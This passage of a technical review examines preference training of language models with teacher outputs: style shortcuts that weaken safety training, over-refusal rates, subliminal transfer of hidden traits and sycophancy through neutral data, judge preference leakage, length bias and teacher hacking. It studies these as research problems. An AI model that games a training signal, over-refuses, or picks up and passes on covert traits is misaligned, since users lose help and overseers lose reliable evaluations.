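Tests of general ability would have shown little sign of the weakened safety training. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of models on UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Each learner's average score varied by at most 2 points across the data sources, though some individual scores shifted more. When GPT-4o's answer was always the chosen response, Mistral v0.3 scored 50 percent on TruthfulQA and 37 percent on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 39 and 43 percent after training on its own ranked answers.

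### Same chosen answers, different rejected ones

The original SafeRLHF pairs and the last setting in the table have the same prompts and chosen answers, and differ only in the rejected answers. Replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the learner's own raised the failure rate by 27 to 37 points for every learner.

So the damage came from always putting the learner's text on the rejected side, not from using outside text. The original pairs contain nothing written by the learner, yet they produced models about as safe as the ranked pools did. The one-sided pairs used by He and colleagues also lowered scores on general benchmarks.

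Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker safety training to a shortcut: if style alone distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, the learner can lower the DPO loss by changing its style without learning when to refuse. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the learner wrote every rejected one, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the pairs came from ranking the learner's own answers, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier, which scores an answer by adding up its weighted features, separated GPT-4o's answers from the learner's almost perfectly, but its scores for the learner's own chosen and rejected answers overlapped.

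They then compared the classifier's loss with the failure rate across all six learners and the different data sources. The safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to tell apart. Pairs that were very hard to tell apart produced less safe models, perhaps because their labels carried too little information about safety.

This is an association, and the sources also differed in who wrote the answers, how good they were and whether a reward model had checked the labels. Attempts to remove specific giveaways didn't clearly help. The failure rate was 51 percent before these changes, 49 percent after matching average lengths, 60 percent after cleaning up formatting, and 53 percent after matching the answers' relevance to the prompt. With 100 requests, none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from no effect.

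False labels are another plausible explanation. All six learners had already received some safety training, so some of their rejected answers were probably refusals. Training against those refusals would teach a learner to refuse less, regardless of style. None of the three controls removed pairs in which the rejected answer was already safe. A better experiment would keep the one-sided sources but drop those pairs. If the failure rate stayed above 50 percent, the shortcut would be the more likely cause.

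### Running the classifier check

*More is Less* doesn't state which features its classifier used, so its loss values are no guide to what counts as too separable. Developers can still run a version of the check on their own pairs in a few minutes on an ordinary computer:

1. Set aside about a fifth of the prompts for testing, and keep all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split.
2. Turn each answer $y$ into a list of numbers $f(y)$, such as its length, its counts of bullet points and headings, and the frequencies of common words.
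3. Put the two answers in each pair in random order and fit a logistic regression for the probability that the first one is the chosen answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (f(y_1) - f(y_2))\big)$$

4. Measure the accuracy on the prompts set aside. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a classifier that always predicts one half has a loss of 0.69.

The two answers have some content in common because they address the same prompt, and subtracting one list from the other removes most of it. The fitted weights $w$ show which features predict which answer wins.

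A classifier's high accuracy on safety pairs can be harmless. If every chosen answer is a refusal and every rejected one complies, a word such as "cannot" identifies the chosen answer, and refusing is what the learner should learn. A second classifier can test whether the models' styles also identify it. This classifier learns to tell the teacher from the learner on harmless prompts, where neither model has reason to refuse, and is then applied unchanged to the safety pairs. Since it has learned only the two models' styles, the learner could use the same clue if the classifier still picks out the chosen answer most of the time.

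In a DNO round, developers should run the check separately on pairs that include the gold response. Pairs of two learner answers contain no clue about the source, so including them would understate the problem.

### Would learner wins weaken the shortcut?

Under DNO's full rule, the teacher's style becomes a weaker clue to the label as the learner wins more comparisons.

The evidence for this comes from general prompts. On harmful requests, a learner that rarely refuses would rarely give a better answer than a teacher that always refuses. Pairs that prefer the learner's answer to the teacher's (S≻T) would therefore be scarcest where the learner most needs safety training. Pairs of the learner's own samples (S≻S) may be more useful here. When one sample refuses and the other complies, both have the learner's style and differ mainly in whether they refuse.

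Nobody appears to have tested whether S≻T pairs make a learner safer. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a setting close to DNO, in which a reward model ranks GPT-4o's answers together with the learner's, but they don't report safety results for it. The closest substitute is their eleven-model pool, which includes both GPT-4o and the learner and allows either to win. The average failure rate with this pool was 22 percent, compared with 54 percent when GPT-4o always won, which is encouraging. However, the pool also included answers from nine other models, so comparisons between the learner and GPT-4o may explain little of the difference.

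### Good training metrics without safer behavior

Pairs written entirely by the learner can also fail. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model safer with DPO. In one of them, the model generated both answers in each pair, with a good refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. After 153 updates, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

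They call the final reward margin, $\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)$, perfect, but a margin has no upper limit. Theirs was 1.03, which corresponds to a DPO loss of about 0.31, well below the starting value of 0.69 but far above the near-zero loss of the GPT-4o pairs. The chosen answers contributed an average of 0.85 to the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means a typical refusal became about 4,900 times more probable. A refusal that started at one in a million would still appear only about 0.5 percent of the time.

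This explains how a model can rank two given answers correctly and still write the wrong kind of answer itself. The metric compares the probabilities of two complete texts, but the model's behavior depends on which words it is likely to start with. Sixteen requests are too few for a precise estimate. The true refusal rate could have been as high as 19 percent, which would still be poor.

Although one model wrote both sides of the Manacá pairs, the refusal itself must have made them easy to tell apart. The experiment is therefore consistent with the shortcut explanation, but it shows that removing differences in source is not enough. It doesn't favour using a teacher either, because the other two attempts used outside pairs and also failed. Menezes and colleagues succeeded with SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data. The final model refused 97.2 percent of 218 harmful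 requests, up from roughly 1–3 percent, and wrongly refused 9.2 percent of 184 acceptable ones.

### Refusals in the learner's own words

Several groups now get refusals from the learner by telling it to refuse and then leaving that instruction out of the training prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, tried this method for the chosen answers in DPO on a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. They also tried refusals written by people, to which the model assigned very low probability. Training on those made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, so they adopted the self-generated ones. They give no figures.

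This failure is the opposite of the one in *More is Less*, where models refused too little. Unfamiliar text can evidently make a learner refuse too much or too little, perhaps depending on what the text appears to have in common with the answers it is compared with.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a matched comparison, replacing outside responses with checked responses from the model being trained lowered the rate of unnecessary refusals from 15.2 to 5.2 percent.

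In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train reasoning models on refusals the models wrote themselves, after a separate safety model removed any unsafe ones. They averaged the rates of harmful replies on three tests with the rate of unnecessary refusals, so lower is better. For Qwen3 8B, this average fell from 19.6 to 4.5 percent, while the best method using a teacher's text reached 15.4 percent. Self-generated data did best for six of seven learners. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which scored 13.6 percent with 1,000 selected teacher examples and 19.1 percent with its own text.

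The methods also differed in their training settings and in how they chose examples, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap. In a more controlled test, two similar-sized models from different families swapped refusal data. Training Qwen3 1.7B on the other model's data with SFT lowered its average reasoning score by 22.6 points. SFT uses no rejected answers, so the classifier shortcut can't be the cause, and unfamiliar text seems to do some harm on its own.

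The instruction to refuse was essential. When Lee and colleagues sampled Qwen3 8B without it and kept only prompts where all five answers were safe, the combined rate was 21.3 percent, slightly worse than before training. The model already handled those prompts well. Ranking has a similar limit, because annotators cannot choose a refusal that is not among the candidates.

This suggests that, for harmful prompts, a DNO developer could instruct the learner to refuse and add one of the resulting samples to the pool, whether or not the pool also includes the gold response. The annotator could then choose a refusal in the learner's own style. No one has tried this in a DNO round, and it would not suit a learner that has never learned to recognize harmful requests.

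Some developers already keep their safety pairs on-policy. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several answers from each SFT model, scoring them with a judge that has a separate safety prompt, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The developers also drop pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

### Traits hidden in neutral text

A teacher can also pass on habits through text that has nothing to do with them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a teacher instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on them, and it began to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues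 found no such transfer between independently initialized models, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a weaker effect even there. With the same base model, the learner's preference exceeded that of every control in 97 percent of their runs, with a median increase of 35 points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, this happened in 19 percent of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile because in their tests it depended on the size of the LoRA matrices and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, did observe it under full training. The risk for DNO is probably greatest when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the learner's own base model.

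Even without the teacher's text, the annotator's choices can pass a trait to the learner. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral learner write five number sequences per prompt. They chose and rejected sequences according to how much more probable each became when a judge model was told to love a certain animal. DPO on these pairs shifted the learner toward that animal, and in some cases a second round strengthened the shift. The learner and judge were copies of the same model, and the selection used the judge's token probabilities, so the result may not carry over to rubric scores from GPT-4o. However, a shared base model is not always necessary, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way of selecting apparently unrelated preference pairs that passes a trait to different learners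 through DPO.

Pairs with a fixed winner may pass on traits in the same way, even if nobody selected the pairs for that purpose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can spread through neutral pairs. Its experiments include the two Qwen3 models that were paired for *Olmo 3*. That pairing had improved mathematics and coding, so gains on those benchmarks don't rule out an unwanted change in behavior.

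## Testing whether the gain is real

In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator, the judge and one of the two opponents, so a higher score could mean better answers or only a closer resemblance to GPT-4o.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on all four reported win rates. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-0613 was 70.2 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for the larger model. But only the smaller model had trained on GPT-4o's scores, so the result may reflect GPT-4o's scoring preferences as much as the two models' abilities.

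### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) study judges that overrate a student model because it learned from the judge or from a related model. This bias differs from self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other.

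On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1 percent of comparisons. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8 percent of them. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},$$

where $A_j$ is the same average for the other student. In this example the two averages are 45.95 and 54.05 percent. Each judge rated its own student 9.15 points above the average, a relative excess of 19.9 percent for GPT-4o and 16.9 percent for Gemini, so the score is 18.4 percent. A score of 24 percent therefore doesn't mean that 24 points of a win rate are spurious.

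The table gives scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students under different relationships between judge and training data.

| Judge's link to the training data | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the answers | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
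| A model from another series of the same family wrote them | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Judge ranked pairs of answers for DPO | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The often-quoted figure of about 24 percent for a judge that also generated the data comes from this one pair of teachers. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score was −0.1 percent with Mistral and 1.7 percent with Qwen2.5 14B. The formula measures only disagreement between the two judges, so these low scores do not rule out bias. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overrated the same student equally, the score would be zero.

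When DNO uses one model as teacher and annotator, the learner trains on the judge's text and preferences, which combines the conditions in the first and last rows. Nobody has measured leakage for that combination. In the SFT experiments, leakage grew with the share of text from the judge, and no amount was clearly safe. Removing the gold response from a DNO run could therefore lower the LC win rate partly by making the learner less like GPT-4o.

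The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small trained classifier told the three students apart about 82 percent of the time. Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without their original style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that students copy their teachers' part-of-speech patterns, while shared word sequences alone don't reliably identify the teacher. A developer could track part-of-speech patterns to see whether a learner is becoming more like its teacher.

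Warning the judge against bias does not seem to help. On human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4's measured bias toward related students was 17.8 without a warning and 18.3 with one. Correcting its verdicts using a separate labelled sample reduced the bias to 7.3.

### What the open-weight annotators rule out

Tsai and colleagues ran a partial control by replacing GPT-4o as the annotator. They used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to score candidates for the Llama learner and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral learner. The table shows LC win rates after three rounds.

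| Learner and opponent | Before training | GPT-4o annotator | Open-weight annotator | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, against GPT-4o | 31.7 | 45.3 | 40.1 | 62 |
| Llama, against GPT-4-0613 | 49.6 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 45 |
| Mistral, against GPT-4o | 6.8 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 82 |
| Mistral, against GPT-4-0613 | 18.4 | 38.2 | 38.7 | 103 |

Much of the measured gain therefore does not depend on GPT-4o's scores. But GPT-4o was still the judge, and the researchers did not record which model wrote the gold responses, so the learners may have trained on GPT-4o's text.

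The Llama results fit the leakage explanation in one respect. Resembling GPT-4o should help more against GPT-4-0613 than against GPT-4o itself, because the judge would favour both sides in the second case. With the open-weight annotator, Llama lost 11.3 points against GPT-4-0613 and only 5.2 against GPT-4o. However, more accurate scores from GPT-4o could produce the same pattern, and Mistral lost nothing against GPT-4-0613.

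The share of the gain that each run kept also depends on the metric. The Llama run kept 94 percent on the raw win rate against GPT-4o. Mistral's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o peaked after the first round, when its answers averaged 8,264 characters, six times their original length.

### Scores that change while the text stays fixed

The annotator's scores may also be biased by position. Tsai and colleagues always listed the gold response last, so a bias against the last position would make the teacher look weaker than it is. In the third Llama round, the learner's average score was only 0.26 points above the teacher's, and a position penalty of that size would account for the whole lead. Developers can avoid this problem by shuffling the candidates in each query. For an existing run, they can check for it by rescoring the responses to a few hundred stored prompts with the gold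 response in each of the six positions.

The gold responses' scores could have fallen in both studies because the prompts got harder or because the annotator's standard changed. Two runs by Rosset and colleagues help separate these explanations. In each round, both runs had the same number of prompts, apparently the same ones, and the same gold responses, and only the learners' answers differed.

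| Round | Gold score, DNO-Restrictive | Gold score, full DNO | Learner's words per answer, DNO-Restrictive | Learner's words per answer, full DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 162 | 162 |
| 2 | 4.77 | 4.62 | 359 | 671 |
| 3 | 4.87 | 4.59 | 256 | 361 |

By the third round, the same gold responses scored 0.28 points lower in the full run. With almost 20,000 prompts per round, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, so the learner's answers probably changed how GPT-4 Turbo scored the gold responses. The two learners' own average scores were nearly equal, so better learner answers aren't an obvious cause. Length may be the cause, since the gold responses scored lower beside the longer answers, but two rounds are little evidence.

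Some of the learner's apparent progress against the teacher may therefore come from a change in the annotator's scoring standard. To check, a developer can rescore a sample of gold responses from later rounds, either alone or beside the original learner's answers to the same prompts. If the gold responses' scores return to the first-round level, the annotator's standard has changed.

### Longer answers

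In the main runs of Tsai and colleagues, the average benchmark answer grew over three rounds from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Llama's median was only 2,796 characters, and about 5 percent of its answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token generation limit. At roughly four characters per token, those answers would account for about two-fifths of the growth in Llama's average.

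The LC win rate uses a regression to correct for this growth. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate how length affects that model's chances of winning. Suppose a model's answers are always 2,000 characters longer than its opponent's and win 60 percent of comparisons. The model might be better, or it might be equally good and benefit from length. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but the LC win rate should be 60 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

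The length correction can also turn a fall in win rate into a rise. Tsai and colleagues trained Llama with ordinary DPO on fixed UltraFeedback pairs, which barely changed its average answer length, from 2,237 to 2,173 characters. Against GPT-4-0613, its raw win rate fell from 62.2 to 54.1 percent, while its LC win rate rose from 49.6 to 66.4 percent. The adjustment depends on how winning varies with length among the model's answers, not on average length alone.

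The same issue affects the evidence for gold responses, shown here as win rates against GPT-4o.

| Llama run | Average characters | Raw (%) | LC (%) | Adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gold response | 2,648 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −3.9 |
| Full DNO, three learner samples | 2,700 | 41.4 | 46.0 | +4.6 |
| Full DNO, five learner samples | 5,324 | 41.8 | 43.9 | +2.1 |

The raw win rates are almost identical, so nearly all of the measured benefit of the gold response comes from the adjustment. Answers in the first two runs were about the same length on average, but the adjustments for those runs differed by 8.5 points.

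Some upward adjustments could come from answers that run on until they hit the length limit. If a model sometimes fails to stop and loses those comparisons, the regression may count the losses as an effect of length and remove them. The LC win rate would then be too high, because failing to stop is a real fault. Tsai and colleagues did not test this. Developers could test it by counting the answers that hit the limit and comparing win rates with and without those prompts.

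Other benchmarks may show problems that the LC win rate doesn't. Liu and colleagues trained a model for three rounds without a length penalty, and its LC win rate more than doubled. But its MT-Bench score fell from 6.59 to 6.41, and its Arena-Hard score was 18.1 percent, compared with 22.1 after DPO on the first round's data alone.

They then added $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ inside the $\sigma$ of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha=0.02$. At the start of a round, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one gets about a quarter of its usual weight. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises by about three-quarters. When they applied this penalty from the second round onward, answers stayed near 2,000 characters, and the raw and LC win rates were almost equal, at 50.3 and 50.5 percent. MT-Bench rose to 7.02 and Arena-Hard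 to 20.7 percent. A DNO developer could use the same penalty, although neither DNO study tried it.

### Teacher hacking

A learner can also copy its teacher's faults. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) measured this using a 3-billion-parameter oracle model whose answers counted as correct. They trained a teacher and a smaller student on some of the oracle's answers, then trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on 200,000 news summarization prompts.

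Over 50 passes through a fixed set of teacher answers, the student kept moving closer to the teacher, even on new prompts, but its distance from the oracle first fell and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. In ordinary overfitting, the student would instead stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

Teacher hacking did not appear when either the teacher or the student generated fresh answers during training, or when training stopped after one to three passes. It got worse when the same number of answers covered fewer prompts. DNO's fresh samples and single pass per round make this form of teacher hacking unlikely. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes on stored gold responses for many passes.

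A student trained on fresh samples can still find shortcuts. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) studies a method in which the teacher predicts each next token of the student's own text, and training reduces the gap between their predictions. The student could shrink this gap by repeating itself, because repetitive text is easy for both models to predict. Sixteen repetitions made the gap 63 times smaller without improving the reasoning. DNO's rubric penalizes repetition, so repetitive answers should score low, but the result shows that agreement with a teacher can be a poor measure of quality.

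### How large a difference must be

For the final Llama model, the raw win rate against GPT-4o has a standard error of 1.76 points. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct it is 1.72. If the two evaluations are independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{1.76^2+1.72^2}\approx 2.5.$$

The 8.3-point gap between these models is more than three times that size, so a different sample of prompts would probably not reverse it. But raw win rates against GPT-4o differ by at most 3.4 points among the four ways of choosing pairs, and chance could easily produce that difference.

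AlpacaEval also reports a standard error for the LC win rate, at most 0.26 points in these runs. Tsai and colleagues warn that this figure covers only the fit of the regression, not the uncertainty from using just 805 prompts. Developers can estimate that uncertainty by resampling the prompts with replacement, refitting the regression, and repeating both steps several hundred times.

Training adds further variation, because another random seed would produce a different model. Neither DNO study measured this. If DNO runs vary as much as the WPO runs of Zhou and colleagues, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the standard error for two single runs rises to

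$$\sqrt{2.5^2+2\times1.2^2}\approx 3.0,$$

and a difference would need to be about 6 points to be convincing.

Analysing the results prompt by prompt and using more seeds would reduce this threshold. Both models answer the same prompts, so the prompt-by-prompt analysis removes some of the noise. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the first part of the error falls from 2.5 to about 1.7 points. Three seeds per configuration then bring the total error to about 2.0 points, low enough to detect a difference of 4 points. Further seeds would help little without more test prompts.

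### A test of the gold response

A direct test would compare the full recipe with three alternatives. All four should use the same starting model and prompts, and the preference runs should also use the same annotator and number of updates.

| Alternative | If the full recipe does clearly better | If the results are about equal |
|---|---|---|
| Six learner answers and no gold response | The gold response helps | The learner's samples and the annotator are enough |
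| SFT on the gold responses, for at most three passes | The learner gains more than imitation provides | The preference stage isn't worth its cost |
| One round on all the prompts | Resampling in later rounds helps | One round is enough |

Some difficult prompts produce pairs only when the gold response is included, so the first comparison needs care. The developer should first draw equal numbers of pairs from each run, then repeat the comparison using only prompts that produce pairs in both. If the advantage disappears, the gold response helps mainly by making difficult prompts usable. If the advantage remains, comparing the learner's samples with the teacher's answer is useful in itself.

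With three seeds for each preference recipe, the test needs nine DNO runs, which would take about 15 days on one machine with four A100 GPUs. The SFT runs add a few hours each. Scoring would take about 576,000 API calls, and collecting the gold responses would take another 64,000. On a smaller budget, the test could compare only the runs with and without the gold response.

The judge should come from a different developer than the teacher and annotator. Even then, it may share their biases, since models train on overlapping text. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), which uses separate judges for training and evaluation in a search task, acknowledges that this separation does not extend to the judges' pretraining data. A few hundred blind human comparisons would therefore help. With 400, the standard error of the win rate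 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Training a second student on gold responses from an unrelated teacher would measure leakage directly. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design to study whether a judge's hidden preference reaches a student. It pairs runs that differ only in the judge's preference, so changes common to both cancel out. Here the two runs would differ only in the teacher. If each teacher rates its own student higher while people see no difference, the higher rating is probably due to leakage. If people and an unrelated judge also prefer one of these students to the learner trained without gold responses, that teacher's answers were useful.

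For the length check, the developer should ask every model for answers of about 300 words and confirm that the answers are close to that length. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for unreliable LC estimates. A gain that remains at matched length is better evidence of improved content than any adjusted score. If the gain disappears, it came largely from longer answers, although some tasks may need more than 300 words.

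After each round, the developer should also test the model on mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Controlling length does not protect these abilities. The length-penalized model of Liu and colleagues still fell from 72.0 to 65.8 percent on GSM8K. If an ability declines equally with and without gold responses, the cause is more likely to be the prompts or the preference training. If it declines only with gold responses, the developer should inspect the pairs in which the teacher wins, starting with the classifier check on style.
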